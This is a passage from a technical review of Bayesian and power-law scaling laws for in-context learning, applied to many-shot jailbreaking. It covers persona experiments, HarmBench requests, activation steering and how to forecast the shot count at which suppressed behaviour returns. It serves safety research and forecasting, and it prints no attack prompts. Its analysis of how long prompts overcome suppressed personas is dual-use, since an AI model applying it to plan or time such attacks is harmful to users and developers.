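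Making the prior ten times smaller always delays the turning point by the same number of shots, here about 5.2. In a power law without a floor, cutting the amplitude multiplies the number of shots needed. The difference matters for long prompts, because delaying the turning point to 256 shots through the prior alone would require a prior of about 10^(−49). Halving κ is much more effective because it doubles n*. A prior of exactly zero would hold for any number of shots, but training is unlikely to produce one.

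The curves also differ in how they approach their limits. In the Bayesian law, the gap between p(n) and P⁺ is (1 − w)(P⁺ − P⁻). Well past the turning point this is approximately

(P⁺ − P⁻) (ρ⁻/ρ⁺) exp(−κ n ln(P⁺/P⁻))

so the gap shrinks exponentially in n. With a prior of 0.001, it is 0.013 at 25 shots, 0.0015 at 30 and 0.00017 at 35, falling ninefold every five shots. The NLL approaches its floor of −ln P⁺ in the same way, since a small gap in probability is nearly proportional to the gap in NLL. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, making the gap nine times smaller takes 81 times as many shots, so the improvement between 25 and 30 shots here would need 2,025 shots.

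On logarithmic axes, the Bayesian curve therefore bends sharply down and then flattens, while Anthropic's jailbreaking curves were straight over long stretches. Averaging may explain the difference. In the invented example, each curve's posterior takes ten shots to rise from 10% to 90%. If the questions in a test had different priors, with turning points spread between 10 and 100 shots, their average would climb gradually over that whole range, and a fit to the average would underestimate κ for every question. Another possibility is that later shots provide less evidence than earlier ones, which the next section covers.

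### A test where the priors are known

Nobody knows what prior a model trained on web text should have for a trait persona, so it is hard to check the fitted value. To avoid this problem, Arora and colleagues returned to GINC and generated documents from five HMMs in equal shares, so the right prior for each was 0.2. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers (8 million to 114 million parameters). Xie and colleagues had given every size the same number of passes through the data, which left the smaller models undertrained. Arora and colleagues gave the smaller models more passes, so all sizes used about the same amount of computation.

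Each test prompt was a series of sequences from one HMM, separated by a marker. The sequences were 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long, and the team recorded the probability of the correct last token in each. The models with one or two layers showed no ICL on this task. For the others, the team fitted the Bayesian law to the curves and examined its parameters. The law also extrapolated these curves better than the power laws did.

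The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, as they should have been, and they were closer to uniform with longer sequences. κ rose with sequence length, especially in larger models. This makes sense because the P values describe only the last token of a sequence, so κ has to account for the information that earlier tokens carry about which HMM produced the sequence, and longer sequences contain more of it. The result also agrees with Xie and colleagues' proof, in which longer examples make the right concept easier to identify.

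Recovering a uniform prior is a fairly easy test, however, because a fit might also return five nearly equal priors if the curves contain little information about them. A training set in which one HMM supplied half the documents and another supplied 2% would have been a harder test, since the fitted priors would have needed to be unequal and in the right order. Arora and colleagues did fine-tune their models on one HMM, and its fitted prior rose, but that does not test whether the law recovers known, uneven shares of the original training text.

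### The martingale test

A good fit to the curve doesn't show that the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when its data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

They use the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have been treated so far. Suppose a language model reads the 50 results and gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovering. Now let the model make up results for several more patients, add them to the prompt, and predict again. In any one run the prediction may shift, but averaged over many runs it should still be 60%, because the made-up patients contain no new information. This is the martingale property. As a formula, for any k,

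p(Z_(n+1) = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = p(Z_(n+k) = z | Z_1, …, Z_n)

where Z_1 to Z_n are the observed results. A model without this property changes its mind, on average, by listening to itself.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The simplest data were coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. Given 50 real flips, each model generated more, and the team checked whether the average drifted and whether the flips varied together as they should. They compared the results with the range produced by a Bayesian reference model. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, deviations were more common. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on a task about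 symptoms and diseases in ordinary language.

Finally, Falck and colleagues checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as data accumulate. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, but came closer to the Bayesian rate in Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3. They concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

They acknowledge that small errors may account for part of the failure on long runs. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. For this reason they mostly used short runs and removed outliers. The failures on bell-curve data came from runs of only 50 numbers.

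The larger problem is that the test applies only to a learner that treats its data as exchangeable. Someone who suspects that a coin might be swapped halfway through can follow Bayes' theorem exactly and still fail the test, because they will expect the hundredth flip to differ from the next one. Language models train on text, where order nearly always matters. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the examples in a prompt are not independent, and the accuracy of their small transformer varied by 10–40% between orders of the same four examples. Falck and colleagues' result still bears directly on the scaling law, which assumes independent examples and so describes the kind of learner they rejected. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) responds by keeping the martingale property but dropping the assumption of exchangeability. It measures a model's uncertainty using the beliefs that the model would eventually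 settle on.

### Coin flips and forgetting

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion by supplying all the flips themselves. They tested openly available models, mostly from 2024, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Without examples, every model favoured heads. The versions without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80% even when the prompt stated the coin's bias. Example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the predictions a lot, though even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias.

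To observe how the language models update, the team used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. A Bayesian model that weights every flip equally reproduced only the general shape of the language models' predictions. The fit improved when the team added a discount factor γ, which multiplies the weight of all earlier flips each time a new one arrives, so γ = 1 means no discounting. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral 7B.

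The discount is often large, although Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount. With γ = 0.88, the value for Llama 3.1 8B, all past flips together count for at most about 8 recent ones, and with the instruction-trained version's 0.47, at most about 2. The scaling law requires evidence to accumulate without limit, which such a learner can't do. However, these values come from flips of a coin whose bias changed, so they may overstate how much the same models forget when the examples are consistent. Gupta and colleagues note that instruction-trained models tend to have lower values of γ, though their results show the reverse for Mistral 7B. They attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors, and say they are not claiming that language models are Bayesian.

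They also found almost no correlation between how much a model attended to each part of the sequence and how good its estimate was. The size of the attention weights would therefore not be enough to explain the updating in terms of attention heads.

### Measuring how far from Bayesian

A model can fail an exact test and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian would. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept the martingale results and measure the average extra NLL that results from using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. They prove that the extra NLL for one order of the examples is the sum of the extra NLL that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over all orders and a nonnegative term that comes from using just one order.

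In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the loss in predicting the next symbol after 256 random zeros and ones was 0.020 and 0.011 bits, or about 0.014 and 0.008 nats. With four symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These losses are small, but they are little evidence of Bayesian updating, because after 256 symbols, counting how often each symbol occurred gives nearly the same predictions as a Bayesian learner. The counting baseline in Chlon and colleagues' comparison differs most from the models after only a few symbols, when it is easy to beat because it gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. They also compared the models with a version that adds one to every count, but for a coin this rule gives the same predictions as a Bayesian with a uniform prior, so it can't serve as a non-Bayesian alternative.

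Theoretical work has made stronger claims. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats ICL as inference about the task in the prompt and argues that uncertainty about that task, not just pretraining, limits performance. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, is more careful, noting that Xie and colleagues' proof holds under specific assumptions, not for arbitrary prompts. It also mentions experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra that compare small transformers' predictions with exact Bayesian answers, and warns that a match doesn't make the training process Bayesian.

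### Stated beliefs and scratch work

Most of these tests read probabilities directly from the model's output, without letting it reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also examined beliefs that models state in words, and varied whether the models could reason first or run code. One of their checks was whether a model's beliefs would guarantee a loss to anyone who bet on them. For example, if a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, someone who bought a bet on each at those prices would pay 1.10 and get back exactly 1.

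They then compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation on two sequential tasks. One was a game of twenty questions, and the other was an invented world of protein classes whose names and statistics changed in every run, so that no model could have memorised them. Without reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models matched the exact posterior when it could be calculated directly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

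That is useful to anyone who wants a model to analyse experimental data, but it doesn't support the scaling law. The law describes how a model's answer probabilities shift as a prompt gets longer. That is a different process from writing out a calculation that follows Bayes' theorem, and one where the models did worse. It is also unclear what the curve would look like for a model that reasons about a long prompt before answering, since the model might recognise the pattern in the examples and reject it.

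Arora and colleagues set out in their abstract to show that ICL approximates a Bayesian learner, but in their discussion they say only that the results are compatible with that view. Other formulas fit equally well, and they also point out that earlier proofs concern toy models far simpler than natural language, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over everything on the web may be beyond current models, though models could still approximate it. A developer can use the law to forecast a turning point without knowing whether ICL is Bayesian. Treating a fitted prior of 0.001 as the model's actual belief in a persona requires more evidence, and outside synthetic data sets like GINC nobody has a true value to check it against.

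## Discounted evidence and activation steering

In the Bayesian scaling law, every shot adds the same amount to the log odds on a task. That conflicts with the power laws that Anthropic measured. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives the right task a prior of 0.001, and that task makes every example fully predictable. The learner's total NLL can't exceed −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, however many examples it reads, because it soon settles on the right task and then predicts almost perfectly. Under a power law with C = 4, α = 0.5 and no floor, the total NLL is 9.1 nats over the first three shots and about 122 over the first 256. A Bayesian learner would need a prior of about 10^(−53) to reach 122 nats. An ICL efficiency below 1 raises the limit but keeps it finite, while the total under this power law keeps growing without limit as shots are added.

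In the March 2026 revision of their preprint, Bigelow and colleagues keep Bayes' theorem but discount the evidence. The evidence from n shots grows as n^(1−β), where the discount β (their α) lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0, every shot counts equally. At β = 0.5, a hundred shots provide only ten times as much evidence as one.

They derive this form from the power law itself:

1. Assume that the NLL of the nth example exceeds its floor by A/n^β.
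2. Add up this excess over the first n examples. The sum is approximately A n^(1−β)/(1−β).
3. Divide the sum by n, the evidence that an undiscounted learner would have collected. This gives a discount factor of γ n^(−β), with γ = A/(1−β).
4. Multiply the undiscounted evidence, n, by this factor to get γ n^(1−β).

However, this result does not recover the power law it started from. Once the log odds are well above zero, the NLL is approximately e^(−log odds). If the log odds grow as γ n^(1−β), the NLL eventually falls faster than any power law. For the NLL to fall as n^(−α), the log odds would have to grow as α ln n, which is slower than n^(1−β). It is therefore safer to treat n^(1−β) as a flexible curve, justified only by how well it fits the data.

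### Steering as a shift in the prior

The formula includes steering because steering might change the prior directly. Bigelow and colleagues use contrastive activation addition. They run the model on questions answered as a persona would answer them, and on the same questions answered the other way. They average the last-token activations over each set and subtract one average from the other to get the steering vector. At steering strength m, they add m times this vector to one layer's activations.

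Their argument relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. If so, a weighted sum of the activations gives the log odds on a persona. Adding m times the vector changes that sum by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Shots then add their evidence on top:

log odds = a m + b + γ n^(1−β)

Here b is the log prior odds without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering strength, and γ is the evidence from the first shot. The probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of n^(1−β). It runs from 0 to 100% because the formula assumes that the persona always gives this answer. An earlier step in the paper has minus signs that would make the probability fall as shots are added, but the paper fits this version.

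Setting the log odds to zero gives the turning point:

n* = [−(a m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−β))

In an invented example with b = −6.9, γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the unsteered log odds are −6.9 + 1.5 n^0.5, which reach zero when √n is 4.6, at about 21 shots. If a is 2.3, one unit of steering multiplies the prior odds by ten, or divides them by ten in the opposite direction.

| Shots (n) | Steered against the persona (m = −1) | No steering (m = 0) | Steered towards the persona (m = 1) |
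|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |
| 16 | 4% | 29% | 80% |
| 25 | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| 36 | 45% | 89% | 99% |
| 64 | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Turning point | 38 shots | 21 shots | 9 shots |

Without the discount, each tenfold cut in the prior odds delays the turning point by the same number of shots. With the discount in this example, the first cut adds about 16 shots and another would add 21, because n* grows with the square of the log prior odds. Lowering the prior is therefore a better defence when evidence is discounted, though it still only delays an attacker with a very long prompt. Holding the turning point at 256 shots takes prior odds of about 4 in 100 billion in this example, compared with a prior of about 10^(−49) in the undiscounted example of the previous section.

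### The persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024). They used five data sets, each with 1,000 yes/no questions built around one persona. The data sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, the persona would answer "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always agreeing.

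They tried 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 shots, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10. For each combination they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. For each persona, they fitted four parameters to the 725 averages from 29 of the strengths, leaving out the two largest in each direction.

To test the formula, they divided the strengths into ten groups of neighbours, usually three at a time. They fitted the formula with one group left out, predicted the probabilities for that group, and repeated this for every group. The held-out points were therefore steering strengths at prompt lengths that the fit had already covered, which is a different test from predicting longer prompts. The 0.98 correlation from the first section is the average over the five personas. They repeated the test on other models and tasks:

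| Test | Correlation on held-out strengths | Correlation for turning points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Traits that models show more readily, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not reported |
| Sentiment labels with shuffled meanings | 0.96 | not reported |

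The correlations for the turning points are more informative than those for all the points. The models adopted the personas after fairly few shots, so many of the 725 averages are on a plateau near 100%, where any S-shaped curve would fit well. Bigelow and colleagues gave these plateaus less weight when fitting. A correlation is also unaffected by a constant error, so predictions that were all ten percentage points too high could still have a correlation of 1.

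The shuffled-label task is a useful addition because it has three possible answers and no persona. Models needed many more shots for it than for the personas. The 70-billion-parameter Llama needed fewer shots, often matching a persona after only a few examples. The weakest result was for traits that models already show, where some curves rose more sharply or levelled off sooner than expected from the discounted evidence.

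All these tasks repeat one format, so it is reasonable to give every example the same γ. But *Stories in Space* (2026), which studies how models' beliefs change as they read free-form text, finds that the evidence varies enormously between such texts, which makes the learning curve hard to model directly.

### Do shots and steering add?

Steering could also work by making each shot more convincing, which would raise γ without changing the prior. In the invented example, raising γ from 1.5 to 2.25 moves the turning point from 21 shots to 9, as one unit of steering does in the table. The two explanations differ at zero shots, where a higher γ leaves the probability at 0.1% and a higher prior raises it to 1%. If log odds are plotted against n^(1−β), the curves for different steering strengths should be parallel if steering shifts the prior, and should start at the same point with different slopes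 if it changes γ.

Bigelow and colleagues found that, at various numbers of shots, the probability of the persona's answer followed an S-shaped curve as they increased the steering strength. With long prompts, the probability was close to its ceiling at every strength, so those prompts are a weak test of the additive formula. The high correlations support the formula, but they don't show how much better a formula that also let steering change γ would do.

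The formula also implies that steering keeps its effect as examples arrive, since a·m doesn't depend on n. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how steered predictions respond to new evidence in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave models a record of coin flips and steered with the difference between activations for records of 75% and 25% heads. They added this vector only once, at the last few positions of the record, and then appended sixteen new flips.

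After new flips, Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of the steering effect, and Qwen3-8B at most 24%. When real flips had produced the same difference in prediction, the models kept 42% and 43% of it. A neutral passage of the same length left the steering effect in place, so the new flips removed it. Qwen3.8-27B instead kept 40% of the steering effect and 29% of the effect of real flips. This might be because three quarters of its layers use a recurrent state instead of attention over earlier positions, but the model is also larger and newer.

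This result narrows where the formula applies but doesn't refute it. Bigelow and colleagues kept the vector in place while the model read the examples, and Li and colleagues accept that this kind of steering acts as a constant shift in the log odds. In the two smaller models, a vector added once, before the model reads the examples, doesn't behave like a prior.

Li and colleagues also tried to steer the amount of evidence behind a prediction. They measured it by how many new flips the old record counted for when the two disagreed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 flips counted for only about 17 new ones, and a record's weight hardly grew beyond 32 flips. They added the difference between activations for records of 64 and 8 flips to the 8-flip record, but it still counted for only 3 to 5 new flips. Steering could change what the model predicted, but this attempt did not make it hold the prediction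 more firmly.

### Where steering breaks down

The formula fails at extreme steering strengths. It predicts that strong enough steering will push the probability of the persona's answer to 100%, but Bigelow and colleagues found that the probability drifted to about 50%, even with long prompts. The S-shaped response held for strengths between about −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questions, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilism sets. The 50% may mean that the model's answers no longer depend on the question, since a model that always said "Yes" would match the persona on exactly half of the questions.

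Theory also gives a reason to expect problems at high steering strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses steering in a simplified model in which each concept is a set of tokens. As the strength rises, the total probability of the target concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve, which agrees with Bigelow and colleagues. However, the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls. The strength at which it peaks depends on the prompt, so the same strength can have different effects on different questions. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts at each setting, which would hide differences between prompts.

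The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Bigelow and colleagues steered every second layer at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. Steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B, and most other layers showed no clear effect. In some models, including Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect on behaviour at all. The formula therefore describes steering at a layer already known to work, and a developer can't use it to find that layer.

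One experiment fits poorly with the idea that in-context examples and steering change the same belief. Bigelow and colleagues built steering vectors from prompts that contained examples, expecting the examples to strengthen the signal. After they scaled all the vectors to the same length, the ones built with examples had a weaker effect than the one built from a single question. They call this result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

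Other researchers have found steering unreliable in general. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from that observation and proposes that a vector's reliability depends on how well the two contrasting sets of activations separate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, treats failures as a sign of where the linear representation hypothesis fails. For example, a concept might be entangled with others, or its direction might change with the context. In either case, a·m would vary between prompts, and the argument that steering shifts only the prior would fail.

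### Two strategies and a rational choice between them

Bigelow and colleagues took the discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), where it described training. The two papers share four authors. Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on known sets of tasks and asked which strategy each would learn. In one of their three settings, each sequence lists balls drawn from an urn, and the transformer predicts the next ball. The training data come from a fixed collection of between 4 and 4,096 urns, each with its own mix of ball types.

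They compared each transformer with two ideal strategies:

- The memorizing strategy uses the mixes of the training urns. It works out which of those urns the sequence probably came from and averages their predictions.
- The generalizing strategy treats every possible mix as equally likely. It counts each type of ball in the sequence, adds one to every count, and predicts in proportion.

Suppose the training urns are 50% red and 90% red, and a sequence has eight red balls and two blue. The memorizing strategy gives an 83% probability that the next ball is red, and the generalizing strategy gives 75%. Both follow Bayes' theorem but start from different priors. On a new urn that is 20% red, the memorizing strategy could never give red a probability below 50%, while the generalizing strategy would approach 20% as the sequence grew.

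The transformers memorized with few urns and generalized with many. At intermediate numbers, they generalized first and drifted towards memorizing as training continued. The other two settings, linear regression and classification, showed the same pattern. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity, assuming that networks favour simple solutions. The memorizing strategy nearly always has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it has to store a table of every urn.

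They treat the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. In the report's notation, the log odds on memorizing are

log odds = γ N^(1−β) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. Since nobody can compute a program's true complexity, the team compressed the code and data for each strategy with four standard tools and took the smallest file. To get ΔK, they raised each file size to a fitted power and then took the difference.

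The term γ N^(1−β) is an effective sample size, the amount of training an ideal Bayesian learner would need to gain as much as the network does. It is smaller than N because the loss falls as a power law during training. The complexity penalty acts as a prior against memorizing, and the lower loss from memorizing acts as evidence for it. The network generalizes early in training and memorizes once the evidence outweighs the prior.

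The switch comes at N* = [ΔK/(γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−β)). At β = 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty quadruples the training needed. More tasks also make the two strategies' predictions more alike, which shrinks ΔL, so N* should grow faster than the number of tasks. The transformers showed this faster growth. In the two longest runs, with 256 and 512 urns trained for 2 million and 10 million steps, the switch occurred, but later than the formula predicted.

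### Predicting outputs without the weights

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three parameters, γ, β and the exponent on complexity, using 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing. They repeated the fit for 72 sets of conditions, each with 11 training runs, varying the network's width, the sequence length and the dimension of the task. On average, the fitted model matched the transformer's predictions with an R² of 0.97 for linear regression, 92% agreement for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urn task. An earlier method that set the mixture weights separately for every combination would have needed more than 900 parameters in many of these sets.

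Removing any of the three parameters made the predictions worse. Without the discount, the formula predicted memorization far earlier than it occurred. This is better evidence for discounting than the derivation alone, since the undiscounted formula could have predicted equally well but didn't.

The fits don't use the network's internals, but the researchers need to know the training tasks to write down both strategies and calculate their losses. Nobody has a list of these tasks for a model trained on web text. The formula also applies only to sequences like those in training, and only after a short initial period of training. Its measure of complexity is rough. In three sets of classification conditions, the code for the two strategies compressed to almost the same size, although the transformers clearly preferred memorizing. To get good predictions there, the team multiplied the size of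 the generalizing strategy's code by five.

Bigelow and colleagues apply the discount to the examples in a prompt, which Wurgaft and colleagues don't do. In the earlier paper's formula, N counts training steps, and the discount applies to what the network gains from training. Within a single sequence, both ideal strategies count every example in full. Wurgaft and colleagues list behavioural shifts within a prompt as a question for future work. The good fits to the persona data support extending the discount to prompts, but the results on urns don't.

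In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) also use the idea that simpler hypotheses start with higher priors, here to study a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it sequences of words produced by random walks on a hidden graph, and it had to name a neighbour of the current word. The 16 words formed a four-by-four grid in one graph and a ring in the other. They fitted the discounted formula with a prior that falls as the graph takes more bits to describe, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted prior was lower for the grid. They take this as a sign that the model infers structure, because they expect a circuit that copies earlier transitions to treat both graphs alike.

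That inference is weak. The grid has 24 links and the ring 16, so a copying circuit would also need more text to cover all the grid's transitions, in the same 3-to-2 ratio as the description lengths. With only two graphs, a straight line relating complexity to the prior fits any result perfectly. The steering experiment is more convincing. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to prompts built from the ring moved the model's preferences about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably both infers the graph and copies transitions from earlier in the text.

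## Fitting a curve and forecasting it

Arora and colleagues compared the power law, the bounded power law and the Bayesian law on the same data, and added a fourth formula. Anthropic had recommended the bounded law because it levels off at both ends, and the standard curve that does this is the logistic function. Written in terms of the logarithm of n, it becomes

NLL(n) = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K

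This is almost the bounded power law, except that the exponent applies to n/n_c alone instead of 1 + n/n_c. The paper's main table prints α with a minus sign, which would make the NLL rise, but the NLL falls in the version they fitted. The logistic law has no theory of ICL behind it, so it shows how well a curve chosen for convenience can do.

### Four laws on the same curves

Arora and colleagues measure error with the normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE). They square the difference between the predicted and measured probability at each n, average the squares, take the square root, and divide by the average measured probability. If a curve averages 50%, an NRMSE of 0.05 means a typical error of 2.5 percentage points.

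The NRMSE is computed on probabilities, not NLL, so it measures little of the error in the early, low part of a curve. It penalises a law that predicts 0.25% where the model gives 2% as much as one that predicts 50% where the model gives 51.75%, although the first error is about 2 nats and the second about 0.03. The first error matters far more for a suppressed behaviour.

On the small models trained on GINC, the synthetic data set with five known tasks, the four laws fitted whole curves almost equally well, with errors of 0.027 to 0.028. Arora and colleagues call this interpolation error, but they fitted and scored each law on the same points. After fine-tuning, the errors were two to three times larger, but the laws were still within 0.002 of one another.

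They also fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. For each model and data set, they built 50 prompts that filled the context window, then dropped the last 10% of the window because many models got worse near its end. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic law, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded law and 0.168 for the power law. The small difference between the logistic and Bayesian laws was one of the few that were statistically significant.

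Even these small gaps depend heavily on one case. For Gemma 7B on the requests based on HarmBench, the logistic law's error was 0.42 and the bounded law's was 0.58. That curve accounts for essentially all of the gap between their averages, and a similar miss accounts for about two thirds of the power law's gap.

All four laws did badly on the HarmBench requests, which are the closest of the six data sets to an actual jailbreak. Errors ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to more than 1.2 for Gemma 2B, whose typical error was larger than the average probability. On the yes/no persona questions, the errors for Llama 3.1 8B were between 0.011 and 0.024. Part of the difference comes from dividing the error by the average probability, which inflates it when the behaviour is rare. Still, the overall averages obscure a hundredfold range of errors, and the largest are on the data that matter most for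 safety.

### Forecasting from the first few shots

The laws differ in accuracy when they are used to predict points left out of the fit. Besides the 5% test on the GINC curves, Arora and colleagues fitted the laws to the first 10%, 20% and 50% of the points and scored them on the rest. The table gives the NRMSE, averaged over models of five depths.

| Law | Parameters for five tasks | Fit to whole curve | Forecast from first 5% | From 10% | From 20% | From 50% |
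|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Bounded power | 20 | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

With 5% of the points, the Bayesian law had the lowest error at all five depths. Its lead looks real, because the laws ranked in the same order in a second set of models that all trained for the same number of steps, with errors of 0.047 for the Bayesian law and 0.157 for the bounded law. With 10% of the points, the plain power law was slightly better on average and better on the three deepest models. With 50%, the laws' errors were about the same.

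The 5% setting is still the interesting one, because a developer with a long context window has to do roughly the same thing, forecasting over a twentyfold range of n. But it provides very little data. If the test prompts filled the models' 1,024-token window, 5% of a curve would be about 13 shots for the shortest examples and 5 for the longest.

Bayes' theorem alone doesn't seem to explain the best Bayesian law's lead, because two other versions follow from the same theorem and forecast no better than the power law. One ties its probabilities together in a different way and had an error of 0.060, about the same as the power law's. The untied version, with 31 parameters, had the worst forecast of all, at 0.182. The best version's advantage seems to come from having few free parameters, some of which (the priors and the ICL efficiency κ) are shared between the five curves, so the early points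 of one curve help to forecast the others. The power law has a separate C, α and K for each task, so its forecast for one curve doesn't use data from the others. A power law with one exponent for all five tasks would be a fairer comparison.

The bounded law's poor forecasts probably have a simple cause. While n is much smaller than n_c,

C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K ≈ C + K − (C α/n_c) n

which is a straight line. Early points can therefore fix only two quantities, the starting height C + K and the initial slope Cα/n_c, and the law has four parameters. The earlier invented example of a bounded curve (C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0 and n_c = 15) has an NLL of 3.55 at four shots. With α = 1 and n_c = 30 instead, it is 3.53. At 240 shots, the two settings give 0.97 and 0.44 nats, or probabilities of 38% and 64%. A fitting routine that has seen only the first few shots will pick between them on the basis of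 noise.

Arora and colleagues report no forecasting test on the real language models in the main text or appendix. Every error they report for those models comes from a fit to the whole curve. They suggest in their discussion that the Bayesian approach extrapolates better from a few shots, but their evidence comes only from the small models trained on GINC. They also write in the abstract that Bayesian laws "accurately predict the conditions" under which suppressed behaviour returns, but this claim describes fits. Testing forecasts would have taken little extra work, since they had already recorded the probability at every shot for the real models.

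### Two curves that agree up to 16 shots

More data in the same range doesn't always solve the problem. Here are two invented power laws, one with a floor and one without:

- No floor: NLL = 4 n^(−0.5)
- Floor of 0.3 nats: NLL = 3.7 n^(−0.6) + 0.3

| Shots (n) | NLL, no floor | NLL, floor | Probability, no floor | Probability, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 14% | 15% |
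| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37% | 37% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 61% | 55% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 78% | 65% |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 88% | 70% |

The two curves never differ by more than 5% from 1 to 16 shots, but at 1,024 shots one NLL is almost three times the other. The curve without a floor predicts that the behaviour will appear in 80% of responses at about 320 shots, while the curve with a floor predicts that it never will, because the floor caps the rate at 74%.

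Between 1 and 16 shots, the curves differ most near four shots, by about 0.09 nats. If the NLL varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1 nat, it takes about 1,100 questions at four shots for that gap to equal three standard errors. Measuring at 256 shots alone would distinguish the curves with far fewer questions, so a developer who can run only one more batch of tests will usually learn more from longer prompts.

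Suppose the curve with a floor is the true one, and someone measures it without noise at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. A straight line fitted to these points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.50. It misses every point by less than 2.5%, and its NRMSE is about 0.03, roughly as good as the fits on GINC. The line forecasts 0.12 nats at 1,024 shots, a probability of 89%, but the true probability is 70%.

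The residuals, the gaps between the points and the line, give a reason to doubt the forecast. The measured NLL is above the line at 1 and 16 shots and below it at 2, 4 and 8, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a curve that bends upwards. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking for trends like this before trusting a forecast. It covers the power laws that developers use to plan training runs, but those also have an amplitude, an exponent and a floor, and the statistical problem is the same. With noisy measurements, a 2% bend might not be visible.

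The paper also finds that, in general, uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the measured range, and that estimating the floor adds uncertainty correlated with that in the other two parameters. For measurements centred on four shots, an exponent that is off by 0.05 makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 16^0.05, or 15%, at 64 shots and 256^0.05, or 32%, at 1,024 shots.

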